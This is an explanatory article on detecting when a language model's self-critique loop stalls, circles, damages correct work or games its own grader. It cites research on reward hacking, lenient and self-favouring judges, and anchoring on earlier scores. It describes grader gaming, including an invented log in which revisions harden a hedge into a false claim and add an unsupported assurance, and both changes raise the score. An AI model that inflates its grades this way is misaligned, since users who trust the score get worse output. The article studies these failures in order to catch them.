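# Detecting when a language model's self-critique loop stops improving its output or games its own grader

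## What is a self-critique loop, and how can it go wrong?

A self-critique loop is a procedure in which a language model drafts an answer to a task, a model (often the same one) grades and criticises the draft, and the first model revises it, repeating until a stopping test is met. Developers run such loops on code, essays, summaries and translations because a second pass sometimes fixes errors in the first and requires only more computing time. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) classifies the technique as "inference refinement", which means improving outputs without changing the model's parameters (its weights, the numbers that training adjusts). The paper uses "self" loosely, to include processes with a separate verifier or critic, as long as no person corrects them.

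More rounds do not always produce a better answer. A loop can continue without improving anything, undo good work, or produce text that gets a higher grade without being better.

### The loop step by step

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard form of the self-critique loop. A single model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, using a separate prompt for each step.

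1. The model receives the task x and writes a first draft, y₀.
2. Under the feedback prompt, the same model reads the task and the current draft yₜ and writes a critique, fbₜ. The prompt asks for a critique that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change. It can also ask for a numerical score.
3. A stopping test checks the critique and the round number. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the original experiments) or when the critique contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score.
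4. Otherwise the model writes a new draft, with the task and all earlier drafts and critiques joined end to end in its prompt: yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ).
5. The loop returns the last draft.

In one of their examples, the task is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N. The first draft uses a loop. The critique is that this is slow brute force, with the formula n(n+1)/2 as the proposed replacement, and the second draft uses the formula.

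The critic in step 2 receives only the current draft, while the reviser in step 4 receives the whole history, though other systems arrange this differently. Step 5 returns the last draft, which may not be the best one. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a preset number of rounds and detected convergence in quality as the two usual stopping conditions. Convergence is hard to detect without a trustworthy measure of quality.

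With GPT-4, the loop raised the share of programs that the model sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%, and a preference score for dialogue replies from 25.4 to 74.6. The score on maths word problems barely changed (92.9% to 93.1%). The early rounds brought most of the gain. When the task was to write a sentence containing a long list of given words, the score, averaged over three models, rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in code and maths by hand. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%, while the reviser misapplied good advice in only 6%. These are 2023 models, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

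*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop built around whole attempts at a task. An actor makes an attempt, an evaluator scores it, and a third component turns the score and the record of the attempt into a written lesson. A memory, usually holding one to three lessons, carries them into the next attempt. The score can come from outside, such as an exact match with a known answer, or from the model itself, such as unit tests (short programs that check other programs) that it wrote for its own code.

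With self-written tests, the loop solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, the loop did worse than GPT-4 alone, solving 77.1% compared with 80.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. A loop that stops when its tests pass returns those wrong programs.

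### The move to outside signals

Researchers have since largely given up on unaided self-critique, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It reports that almost every new system it covers bases its critique on something outside the model, such as the result of running code, a retrieved document, an error detector or a solver. Chen, Wang and Qu connect this to an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that, without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. The survey covers only a sample of papers. Keyword rules sorted them, and a single annotator corrected the sorting, so "almost every" is better read as an informed judgement than as a measured share.

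The survey also ranks the signals from highest to lowest as proof checkers, code execution, learned judges, and the model's own confidence. Chen and colleagues find that the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement use signals near the top of this ranking, but they call this a qualitative pattern.

An outside signal reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A program can pass every test and still be wrong. If the model writes both the code and the tests, the tests can share the code's mistakes, so the signal is only partly independent. For an essay or a piece of advice, there is usually nothing to run, so the loop has to rely on a model's grade.

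### Grader, true quality and log

The grader is whatever scores or accepts drafts inside the loop. It may be a prompted model, a test suite or a simple rule. True quality is how well a draft meets the standard the grader stands in for, such as human readers' ratings, hidden tests or how the result performs in use.

Nobody observes true quality directly. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) calls it an idealisation that studies approximate with independent tests or expert review, and asks researchers to state what their independent check measures. This advice is hard to follow. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on systems that rewrite their own prompts, Wahi (2026) admits that human engineers supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 code directories in a benchmark. A model tuned to agree with the engineers scored the other 39.

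The log is the stored record of the loop, in order. To be of use for diagnosis it has to hold:

- every draft in full, including discarded ones, since a return to an old draft shows up only in comparison with it;
- the critique behind each revision;
- each score, together with the raw grader output from which the software read it;
- the grader's prompt and everything else in its context at that moment, such as earlier drafts and scores;
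- the result of every tool call, such as a test run;
- the draft that the loop finally returned, and the rule that stopped the loop and picked that draft.

A grader's parsed scores can hide a failure that is visible in its raw output. In one of Wahi's systems, an optimiser repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5, and kept the version whose ratings came closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The grader then returned prose with no ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the grader's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt.

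*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that an essay-editing loop inflated its grades more when the grader and author were given the same number of earlier rounds. This result supports recording the context each receives.

### Four ways a loop degenerates

A stalled loop changes the draft little or not at all while errors remain. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) describes the underlying condition as a system taking its own output as its next input, receiving no outside evidence, and changing less information with each pass. A productive step brings in new information, applies a verifiable operation, or tests a guess against an outside constraint. Madaan and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, sometimes repeated its draft unchanged even when they supplied the feedback themselves.

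A circling loop returns to earlier drafts or alternates between versions. One plausible cause is a task with conflicting criteria. When the *Self-Refine* loop invented acronyms for titles, a revision could improve one aspect and worsen another, and a critic that always criticizes the weaker aspect would make the drafts alternate. Reflexion had a crude guard against repetition in a text-based household simulation. The system ended the attempt and wrote a lesson if the agent had repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles.

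A loop can also damage correct work. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. It solved 60% in a single attempt, 68% with their full loop, and 52% when they removed the tests from the loop. Their explanation is that without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program already worked, so it kept making harmful edits.

Finally, a loop can game its grader, raising the score while true quality stays flat or falls. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised a grader's pass rate for written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the grader's favoured vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

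A loop that stops changing because its answer is right has not failed in any of these ways. Once the sum function uses the formula, there is little left to fix, and the next round should return the draft unchanged. But the loop's drafts and critiques can look the same whether it has finished or stalled. In the *Self-Refine* maths experiment, ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and its critique amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. If both figures cover the same problems, at least 19% of the answers were wrong but were still approved.

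### An invented log

Suppose a model has to summarise a bridge inspection report. A person has marked ten facts that the summary should contain, and a draft's true quality is the number of those facts it states correctly. The same model grades each draft from 1 to 10, with the earlier rounds in its context.

| Round | State of the draft | Grader's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First draft; four facts missing | 6 | 6 |
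| 2 | Adds the closure date and the repair cost | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | Firmer tone; "may be corroded" has become "is corroded" | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | Adds headings and a line claiming that every figure has had a check | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Drops the headings and the line; word for word the draft of round 3 | 9 | 7 |

Only round 2 improved the summary, but the scores (6, 7, 8, 9, 9) rose steadily and then levelled off, so a rule that waits for the score to settle would stop here and report success. Round 3 turned a correct statement into a false one, and the score still rose. In round 4, the headings and the unsupported assurance earned another point, though no facts changed. Round 5 circled back without making progress. The summary never included two of the ten facts.

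Round 5 would also have scored 9 if it had left the round 4 draft unchanged (a stall) or if all ten facts had been in place (a finished job). Comparing the drafts is enough to catch the circle, and it also shows that the same text scored 8 in round 3 and 9 in round 5. The damage and the gaming are harder to catch because detecting them requires the last column, which a real log does not have.

### Gaming without intent or training

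Grader gaming is the loop's version of reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by maximising a numerical reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Call a way of behaving a policy, π, and its expected reward J(π). Two reward functions are hackable if some pair of policies exists that they rank in opposite order:

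J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, then cleaning the attic (reward 1) beats cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (reward 0), although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the reward leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible, so not every incomplete reward is hackable.

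The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several terms related to reward hacking, including specification gaming, reward overoptimisation and reward tampering (corrupting the process that produces the reward). It traces reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on how bad the outcome must be. Skalse and colleagues require true quality to fall while the reward rises, so they don't count cases where quality stays level. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires true reward to fall below what a baseline policy achieves. Wahi also counts cases where quality stays level, as do Pan and colleagues, who write specifically about loops. In the bridge log, round 3 meets Skalse and colleagues' definition, while round 4 counts only under the broader one.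 If the first draft is the baseline, no round counts under the *Correlated Proxies* definition, because 7 is still above the first draft's 6. The broader definition suits loops best, because a user who trusts the score runs extra rounds that don't improve the output.

Most research on reward hacking concerns training, in which the reward changes the model's weights. A self-critique loop leaves the weights unchanged, but as Pan and colleagues point out, it still optimises against an imperfect stand-in for what people want, which is the condition reward hacking requires. The critique identifies changes that would raise the grade, and the next draft makes them. Some improve the text (the missing closure date) and others don't (the headings), but the loop keeps both because both raise the score. No component has to represent the grader's weakness or intend to exploit it; Wahi notes that retaining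 high-scoring outputs can be enough. Memory strengthens the effect. In the field report, the component that drafts revisions keeps the grader's earlier objections in its context during retries, and Wahi identifies this as the way a retry loop can end up satisfying the grader instead of doing the task.

A loop can use an imperfect grader without gaming it. A grader that gives every draft two points too many still ranks all drafts correctly, so revising against it does no harm. Revising can do harm when the grader's error varies with things a revision can change, such as tone or layout. Wahi therefore suggests reporting the score, the true quality and, if the two share a scale, how far the gap between them has moved from its starting value. If the two columns of the bridge log share a scale, the gap runs 0, −1, 1, 2, 2.

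## How well does a model grade its own work?

To measure the gap between a grader's score and true quality, someone has to label at least a sample of drafts as good or bad. Two error rates then describe how reliable the grader's verdicts are: how often it accepts bad drafts and how often it rejects good ones.

The false-acceptance rate is the share of bad drafts that the grader accepts. The false-rejection rate is the share of good drafts that it rejects. Discrimination, or J, combines them:

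J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts 70% of drafts at random accepts 70% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones, so its J is 0 and its verdicts carry no information. A negative J means the grader accepts bad drafts at a higher rate than good ones. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing between model judges.

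Suppose that people label 100 drafts, 90 of them good and 10 bad, and that two graders judge them all.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts accepted / rejected | 86 / 4 | 72 / 18 |
| Bad drafts accepted / rejected | 9 / 1 | 2 / 8 |
| Agreement with the labels | 87% | 80% |
| False-acceptance rate | 90% | 20% |
| False-rejection rate | 4.4% | 20% |
| J | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Grader A agrees with the labels more often than grader B, but its approval barely raises the chance that a draft is good. Before grading, 90% of the drafts were good. Grader A accepts 95 drafts, of which 86 (90.5%) are good, while grader B accepts 74, of which 72 (97.3%) are good.

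### Why high agreement can hide a weak grader

Agreement averages a grader's success on good drafts and its success on bad ones, weighted by how many of each the sample contains. If g is the share of good drafts, then

agreement = g × (1 − false-rejection rate) + (1 − g) × (1 − false-acceptance rate)

When 90% of drafts are good (g = 0.9), a grader's accuracy on bad drafts counts for only a tenth of its agreement score. A rule that accepts every draft would score 90%, higher than either grader. The share of good drafts can also change while a loop runs. If revision raises it from 50% to 90%, grader A's agreement climbs from 53% to 87% even though the grader hasn't changed.

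Cohen's kappa, a common measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, correctly gives grader A a low score (0.07). But it gives grader B only 0.35, although the same two error rates would give 0.60 on an evenly split sample. *Balanced Accuracy* objects to kappa because, when one class is rare, kappa can fall towards zero even for a judge that handles that class well.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found grader A's pattern in real models. In the study, 14 models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of these models, and only about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those two rates would agree with the experts on about 91% of items and have a J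 of 0.21. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback and rejected 53.5% of the invalid, which gives lower agreement (about 82%) but a higher J (0.37). Pooling the judges helped little. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and letting any four judges veto an item raised that to 30.9%.

Repeatability is also a poor guide to whether a judge's verdicts are right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a judge can reproduce its verdicts almost perfectly on a second run (reliability above 0.95) even though those verdicts depend heavily on which answer came first. Even when a judge agrees closely with people, its scores can lead to false conclusions. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), when agreement was 0.90, significance tests on raw judge scores from a rating scale still found too many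 differences that didn't exist. The false alarm rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99.

### How self-grades drift over ten rounds

All these figures describe a grader at one moment, but its errors can change as the drafts change from round to round in a loop. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) followed six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, through ten rounds of self-refinement. In its loop, the model sees only the latest draft and critique, and it keeps a revision only if it scores the revision higher than the draft.

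They used three kinds of task:

- translating 100 sentences into English from each of Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with scores from 0 (perfect) down to −25
- writing a text that contains about 30 given words, where only full coverage counts as success
- solving 100 competition maths problems, scored right or wrong

Two statistics describe what the paper calls self-bias. The first is the mean error of the model's scores, where θ̂ᵢ is the model's score for draft i and θᵢ is the draft's true quality:

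Bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

A positive value means that the model overrates its own drafts. A mean of zero can still hide lopsided errors, so the second statistic, distance skewness, measures how asymmetric the errors are. With xᵢ as the error on draft i and γ as the point of symmetry (zero, for a fair grader), it is

dSkew = 1 − Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ + xⱼ − 2γ|

The distance skewness of a grader's errors ranges from 0, when the errors are symmetric around zero, to 1, when every error is the same size and in the same direction. A grader that overrates one draft by 10 points and underrates two others by 5 points each has a mean error of zero but a distance skewness of 0.25.

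Self-bias grew over the rounds in nearly every setting. For translation, the true scores came mostly from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference, so the researchers also had a graduate student score samples of 50 Yoruba translations by hand. These are the errors against the student's scores:

| Model | Mean error, first draft | Mean error, tenth round | Skewness, first draft | Skewness, tenth round |
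|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations, so the growth came from the models giving them higher scores. For example, one sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's first draft reversed the meaning, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, "At this point" had become "Presently" and "he added" had become "he elaborated", but the mistake remained. The human score was still −11, while GPT-4's had risen to 0, a perfect score. The revisions did improve fluency and understandability on a separate automatic measure, but the prompt's instruction was to correct errors.

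The word-coverage task suggests one reason self-grades become less accurate. GPT-3.5's first texts covered all the words only about 2% of the time, and the model could easily spot that words were missing. When that rate reached about 20%, around the fifth round, its overrating rose sharply. A few missing words are harder to notice than a dozen, so a grader that does well on first drafts may do badly on the more polished drafts a loop produces later.

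Selection probably contributes too, since the loop keeps revisions whose scores rose by mistake. Xu and colleagues saw the same inflation without any revision, when a model wrote several translations of a sentence and picked the one it scored highest. LLaMA2-7B's mean error rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

Larger model size and outside feedback both reduced the bias. In the largest LLaMA2 model (70 billion parameters) it levelled off after the fifth round, while in the two smaller ones it kept growing. Outside feedback had a stronger effect. When a separate model reported the place, type and severity of each error, but not the correction, translation quality rose steadily. With this help GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice in two rounds, and the human score went from −11 to −1. However, the feedback model could see the reference translation, which a loop in ordinary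 use doesn't have. The experiment shows that these models could use an accurate critique, but not how to get one without a reference translation.

### Does a model favour its own text?

A model may overrate its own drafts because it favours them or because it misses errors in anyone's work. Both would produce the same results in the ten-round experiment. Using a grader from another model family might correct the first problem but not the second.

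The usual test for self-preference gives a model two unattributed answers to a question, one of them its own, and counts how often it picks its own. Since its own answer may be the better one, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the model's choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' answers. Their measure is a difference between two rates of agreement:

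bias = P(model picks its own | people prefer its own) − P(model picks the other | people prefer the other)

For GPT-4, this difference was 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520, the highest of the eight models. Three models had negative values, meaning they underrated their own work.

One explanation for self-preference is that models recognise their own text. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models which are better at identifying their own text also favour it more, although Wataoka and colleagues point out that the work lacked a comparison with human raters. The correlation also doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models grade selections instead of generated text to remove the influence of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. When quality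 was matched, labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. So calling the draft "your previous answer" in a loop's grading prompt could be enough to inflate the grade.

The rival explanation is that models favour familiar text, whether or not they recognise it as their own. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own output tends to have low perplexity for it. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and found that most of the judges favoured the less surprising answer, several more strongly than people did. Within a group, whether the judge had written the answer made little difference for four of the six models. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so the explanation remains untested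 for that model.

If a grader favors familiar text, that would be a problem for a self-critique loop, because each revision rewrites the text in the grader's own style. Xu and colleagues had models paraphrase another system's translations without trying to improve them. Quality fell, and the models overrated the paraphrases more than the originals.

### When the preference is justified

A strong model may pick its own answer because the answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with maths problems, factual questions and programming exercises, where the correct answer is known. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked only at pairs with exactly one correct answer and computed two ratios:

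- legitimate self-preference: of the times the judge chose itself, the share in which it was right
- harmful self-preference: of the times the judge's own answer was the wrong one, the share in which it chose itself anyway

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B (an open model with 72 billion parameters) was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, largely because it seldom gets these problems wrong. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it in 86% of cases. The 86% figure is the relevant one for a self-critique loop, because the loop needs a critic when the draft is wrong.

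*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a judge's bias toward its own answers on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Its DBG score is the win rate that the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of three other models gives them. In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so the judge's preference was not evidence of bias. The bias shrank with model size, from 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 for one with 14 billion. However, scores of a few points mean little because the panel agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 test comparisons.

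The two studies seem to disagree about size. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models cling harder to their wrong answers, while Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models. An identity from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, helps to reconcile them. In the terms used above, with "good" meaning that the judge's own answer really is the better one, it reads

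bias = (share of bad answers × false-acceptance rate) − (share of good answers × false-rejection rate)

A stronger model produces fewer bad answers, so its overall bias can fall even while its false-acceptance rate rises. The identity also shows that a grader can have low bias without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If half the answers are good and the grader flips a coin, both the bias and J are zero.

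Roytburg and colleagues then tested how much of the harmful preference depends on the answer being the judge's own. For each question a judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and asked the judge to compare that with the same reference. If the judge picks the other model's wrong answer just as often, it is not favouring its own work. Across 37,448 comparisons in reruns of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B's rate was 54.1%, of which 20.0 points exceeded the control, based on only 20 questions. In the reruns of Panickssery's summarisation experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own. Some excess remained on factual multiple-choice questions, particularly in the larger Qwen models.

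This result weakens the claim that models favour their own answers, but it doesn't make self-grading any safer. The judge still accepted its own wrong answers, and would have accepted another model's nearly as often. Replacing it with a different grader of similar ability would therefore help only modestly. Larger gains would have to come from a more capable grader or from evidence outside the text.

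### Earlier scores as anchors

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to drift towards it, even when they know the number is arbitrary. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight model judges for it, using 20 fixed texts and a scale from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. Each judge scored each text under three conditions: with no history, with a note that the text was a revision, and with a note giving an attempt number and a previous score. The previous scores were random numbers below 4.

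Across about 185,000 valid scores, seven of the eight judges gave the same texts lower scores when they saw a previous score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. For one story, GPT-4.1's most likely grade fell from 5 to 4 when it saw a previous score, and the size of that score hardly mattered.

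A second experiment used 441 advertising and messaging campaigns that people had sorted into three compliance classes. On 222 cases an earlier classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when it started afresh and 11.3% of the time when it saw the earlier wrong label. Seeing the wrong label therefore cut corrections by about half. On cases the classifier had got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false earlier label, and it then mislabeled 17 of the 167 cases it had labeled correctly without seeing one.

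A self-critique loop often keeps its grades in the prompt, but these anchors differ from the ones Kapetanovic and colleagues tested. They are the grader's own scores, they carry some information about the previous draft, and they usually rise. A low early grade might keep the score too low after the draft improves, and a high one might keep it too high after a revision damages the draft. The second effect would explain why the repeated summary in the bridge log scored a point higher the second time, but it is an extrapolation because the study didn't test high anchors. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the attempt count that came with it.

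Five scores from a grader that saw its earlier scores are not independent measurements, so a steady rise may partly reflect the influence of each score on the next. Telling the judge to ignore the history worked on the campaign labels but not on the numerical scores, where the drop went from 0.43 to 0.46 points in a test on one text. The reliable remedy is to grade in a fresh context, where the grader sees neither earlier drafts nor earlier scores. Whether the grader should share the writer's other context is a separate question, relevant to grader gaming.

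### Which findings hold for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. On questions with a known answer, this helps them reject their own mistakes. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured harmful self-preference on maths at 71.0% for Qwen2.5-32B answering at once, 56.2% when it reasoned briefly first, and 34.6% for a reasoning model built on the same base. The reasoning model was judging its own mistakes, which were a different set from Qwen2.5-32B's. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) similarly finds that judges that reason first are less influenced by the length and order of answers.

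Reasoning does not consistently reduce bias. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, brief reasoning reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in Qwen models. On open-ended questions, Chen, Wang and colleagues measured a bias of 4.8 points in a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B, 2.6 in the ordinary version, and 0.6 in QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. All three biases are within the uncertainty of their panel. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, still showed anchoring, and asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased its drop on the single test text from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

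Models from 2025 are still lenient towards bad work and sensitive to earlier scores, but the older claim that models favour their own text because it is their own has lost most of its support. The later experiments neither confirm nor overturn the finding that self-bias grows over ten rounds, because they score single answers instead of successive revisions.

### Checking a grader on labelled drafts

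A grader's error rates depend on the model, the prompt and the task, so general results can't show that a particular grader is reliable. A developer can measure that grader's error rates directly.

1. **Collect drafts from the loop itself.** Include late rounds and discarded drafts, since errors in polished text are harder to catch. Aim for at least 50 bad drafts as well as 50 good ones. J doesn't depend on the mix, so it is fine to oversample the bad ones. With 10 bad drafts, a measured false-acceptance rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. With 50, the range is about 79% to 96%.
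2. **Have people label the drafts as good or bad** without seeing the grader's scores or the round number. Where quality depends on an outcome that the text doesn't reveal, label by the outcome. Let two people label some of the same drafts, because a grader can't meaningfully agree with the labels more than the labellers agree with each other.
3. **Run the grader exactly as the loop runs it**, with the same prompt, history and pass mark. Then run it again in a fresh context, without any mention of who wrote the draft. A difference between the two runs measures the effect of the history and the label. Count unreadable verdicts instead of dropping them. In Jain and colleagues' experiment they made up 9.7% of the total.
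4. **Compute both error rates and J**, with their margins of error. If the grader gives numerical scores on the same scale as the human ones, compute the mean error and the skewness too.
5. **Compare early rounds with late ones.** If the false-acceptance rate climbs, the pass rate will climb with it even when quality stands still.
6. **Correct the pass rate, if J allows it.** The share of drafts that a grader passes equals the false-acceptance rate plus J times the true share of good drafts. Turned round, this gives:

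   true share of good drafts = (pass rate − false-acceptance rate) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a human-labelled sample to correct the raw pass rate, and shows that the raw rate can be too high or too low. If the grader accepts 30% of bad drafts and rejects 10% of good ones, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 75% of drafts are good and too low when more than 75% are.

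For grader B in the table, the formula gives (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90, the right answer. It also gives 0.90 for grader A, but that estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the false-acceptance rate. If the true rate were 85% instead of 90%, the estimate would be 95%, and if it were 95%, the estimate would be zero. A grader with a J that close to zero can't be used to decide when to stop the loop or which draft to keep, however many drafts it scores. The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same on new drafts, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption even for single answers. A change of model, prompt or task therefore requires a new sample. A grader's errors can be estimated without labels, but only under further assumptions.

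## How can a stalled loop be told from a finished one?

Comparing a loop's drafts with one another can show that they have stopped changing, but not whether the final draft is good. Telling a finished loop from a stalled one requires either a check of correctness from outside the loop or a comparison of each revision with the critique that prompted it. Measuring the change between drafts is still useful because it takes almost no compute, doesn't depend on the grader, and directly shows when a loop keeps returning to earlier drafts.

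### Measures of change between drafts

Normalised edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one draft into another, divided by the length of the longer draft. It is 0 when the drafts are identical and 1 when turning one into the other takes as many edits as replacing the whole draft. Edits can be counted in characters or words.

The share of new word triples is the fraction of a draft's three-word sequences that appear in no earlier draft.

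Embedding distance aims to capture change in meaning instead of wording. An embedding model converts a text into a vector (a long list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two drafts with vectors u and v,

embedding distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, so the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

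These measures usually compare a draft with the one just before it. To catch a return to older text, a developer can also compute the distance to the nearest earlier draft:

nₜ = the smallest of d(draft t, draft i) over all i < t

Here d can be the edit distance or the embedding distance.

Suppose a loop produces three drafts of one sentence, and the source document gives June, not May, as the month of closure.

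1. The bridge will close in May for urgent repairs.
2. The crossing will shut in May for essential repairs.
3. The bridge will close in May for urgent repairs.

Draft 2 replaces three of the nine words, so its word-level edit distance from draft 1 is 3/9 = 0.33. Only one of its seven triples, "in May for", occurs in draft 1, so the share of new triples is 6/7 = 0.86.

| | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|
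| Edit distance from the previous draft | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share of new word triples | 0.86 | 0 |
| Edit distance to the nearest earlier draft | 0.33 | 0 |

The top row shows that the loop is still changing the text at draft 3, but the other two rows show that it has gone back to draft 1. None of the rows shows that the month is wrong in every draft. Correcting draft 1 by changing only "May" to "June" would give an edit distance of 0.11 and a new-triple share of 0.43. Both values are lower than those for swapping in three synonyms, which doesn't improve the text.

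Most of the synonyms would have little effect on embedding distance, but the same might well be true of the corrected month. Cutoffs are also hard to transfer between embedding models. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, notes that raw cosine similarities bunch near the top of the scale even for texts with different meanings. He corrects for this by fitting a rising curve that maps raw similarity onto people's ratings of sentence pairs. On the corrected scale, 95% of the pairs that people considered highly similar scored above about 0.65. That figure is for one embedding model, and a rule such as "stop at 0.90" can be strict with one model and lax with another. The correction leaves the order of similarities unchanged, so a trend within one loop is safer evidence than a fixed cutoff.

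### Detecting a circling loop

An exact repeat is easy to find, but a loop can also alternate between two families of similar drafts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Texts from even rounds came to resemble one another, and so did texts from odd rounds. The researchers scored this pattern by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier:

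τ = 1 − (1 / (M − 2)) × Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summed from i = 3 to M

M is the number of rounds and d is the normalised edit distance. A τ of 1 means that every text is identical to the one two rounds back. For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. For paragraph polishing, which is closer to what a self-critique loop does, τ was 0.86. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched at random among four prompts and when they alternated among four models, so adding a second model is not guaranteed to break it.

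A high τ alone does not prove that a loop is circling, because a frozen loop that returns the same draft every round also scores 1. In a two-step circle, the newest draft is close to the one from two rounds earlier but clearly different from the one just before it, so identifying the circle requires measuring both distances. τ also detects only returns after two rounds, while the distance to the nearest earlier draft detects a return after any number of rounds.

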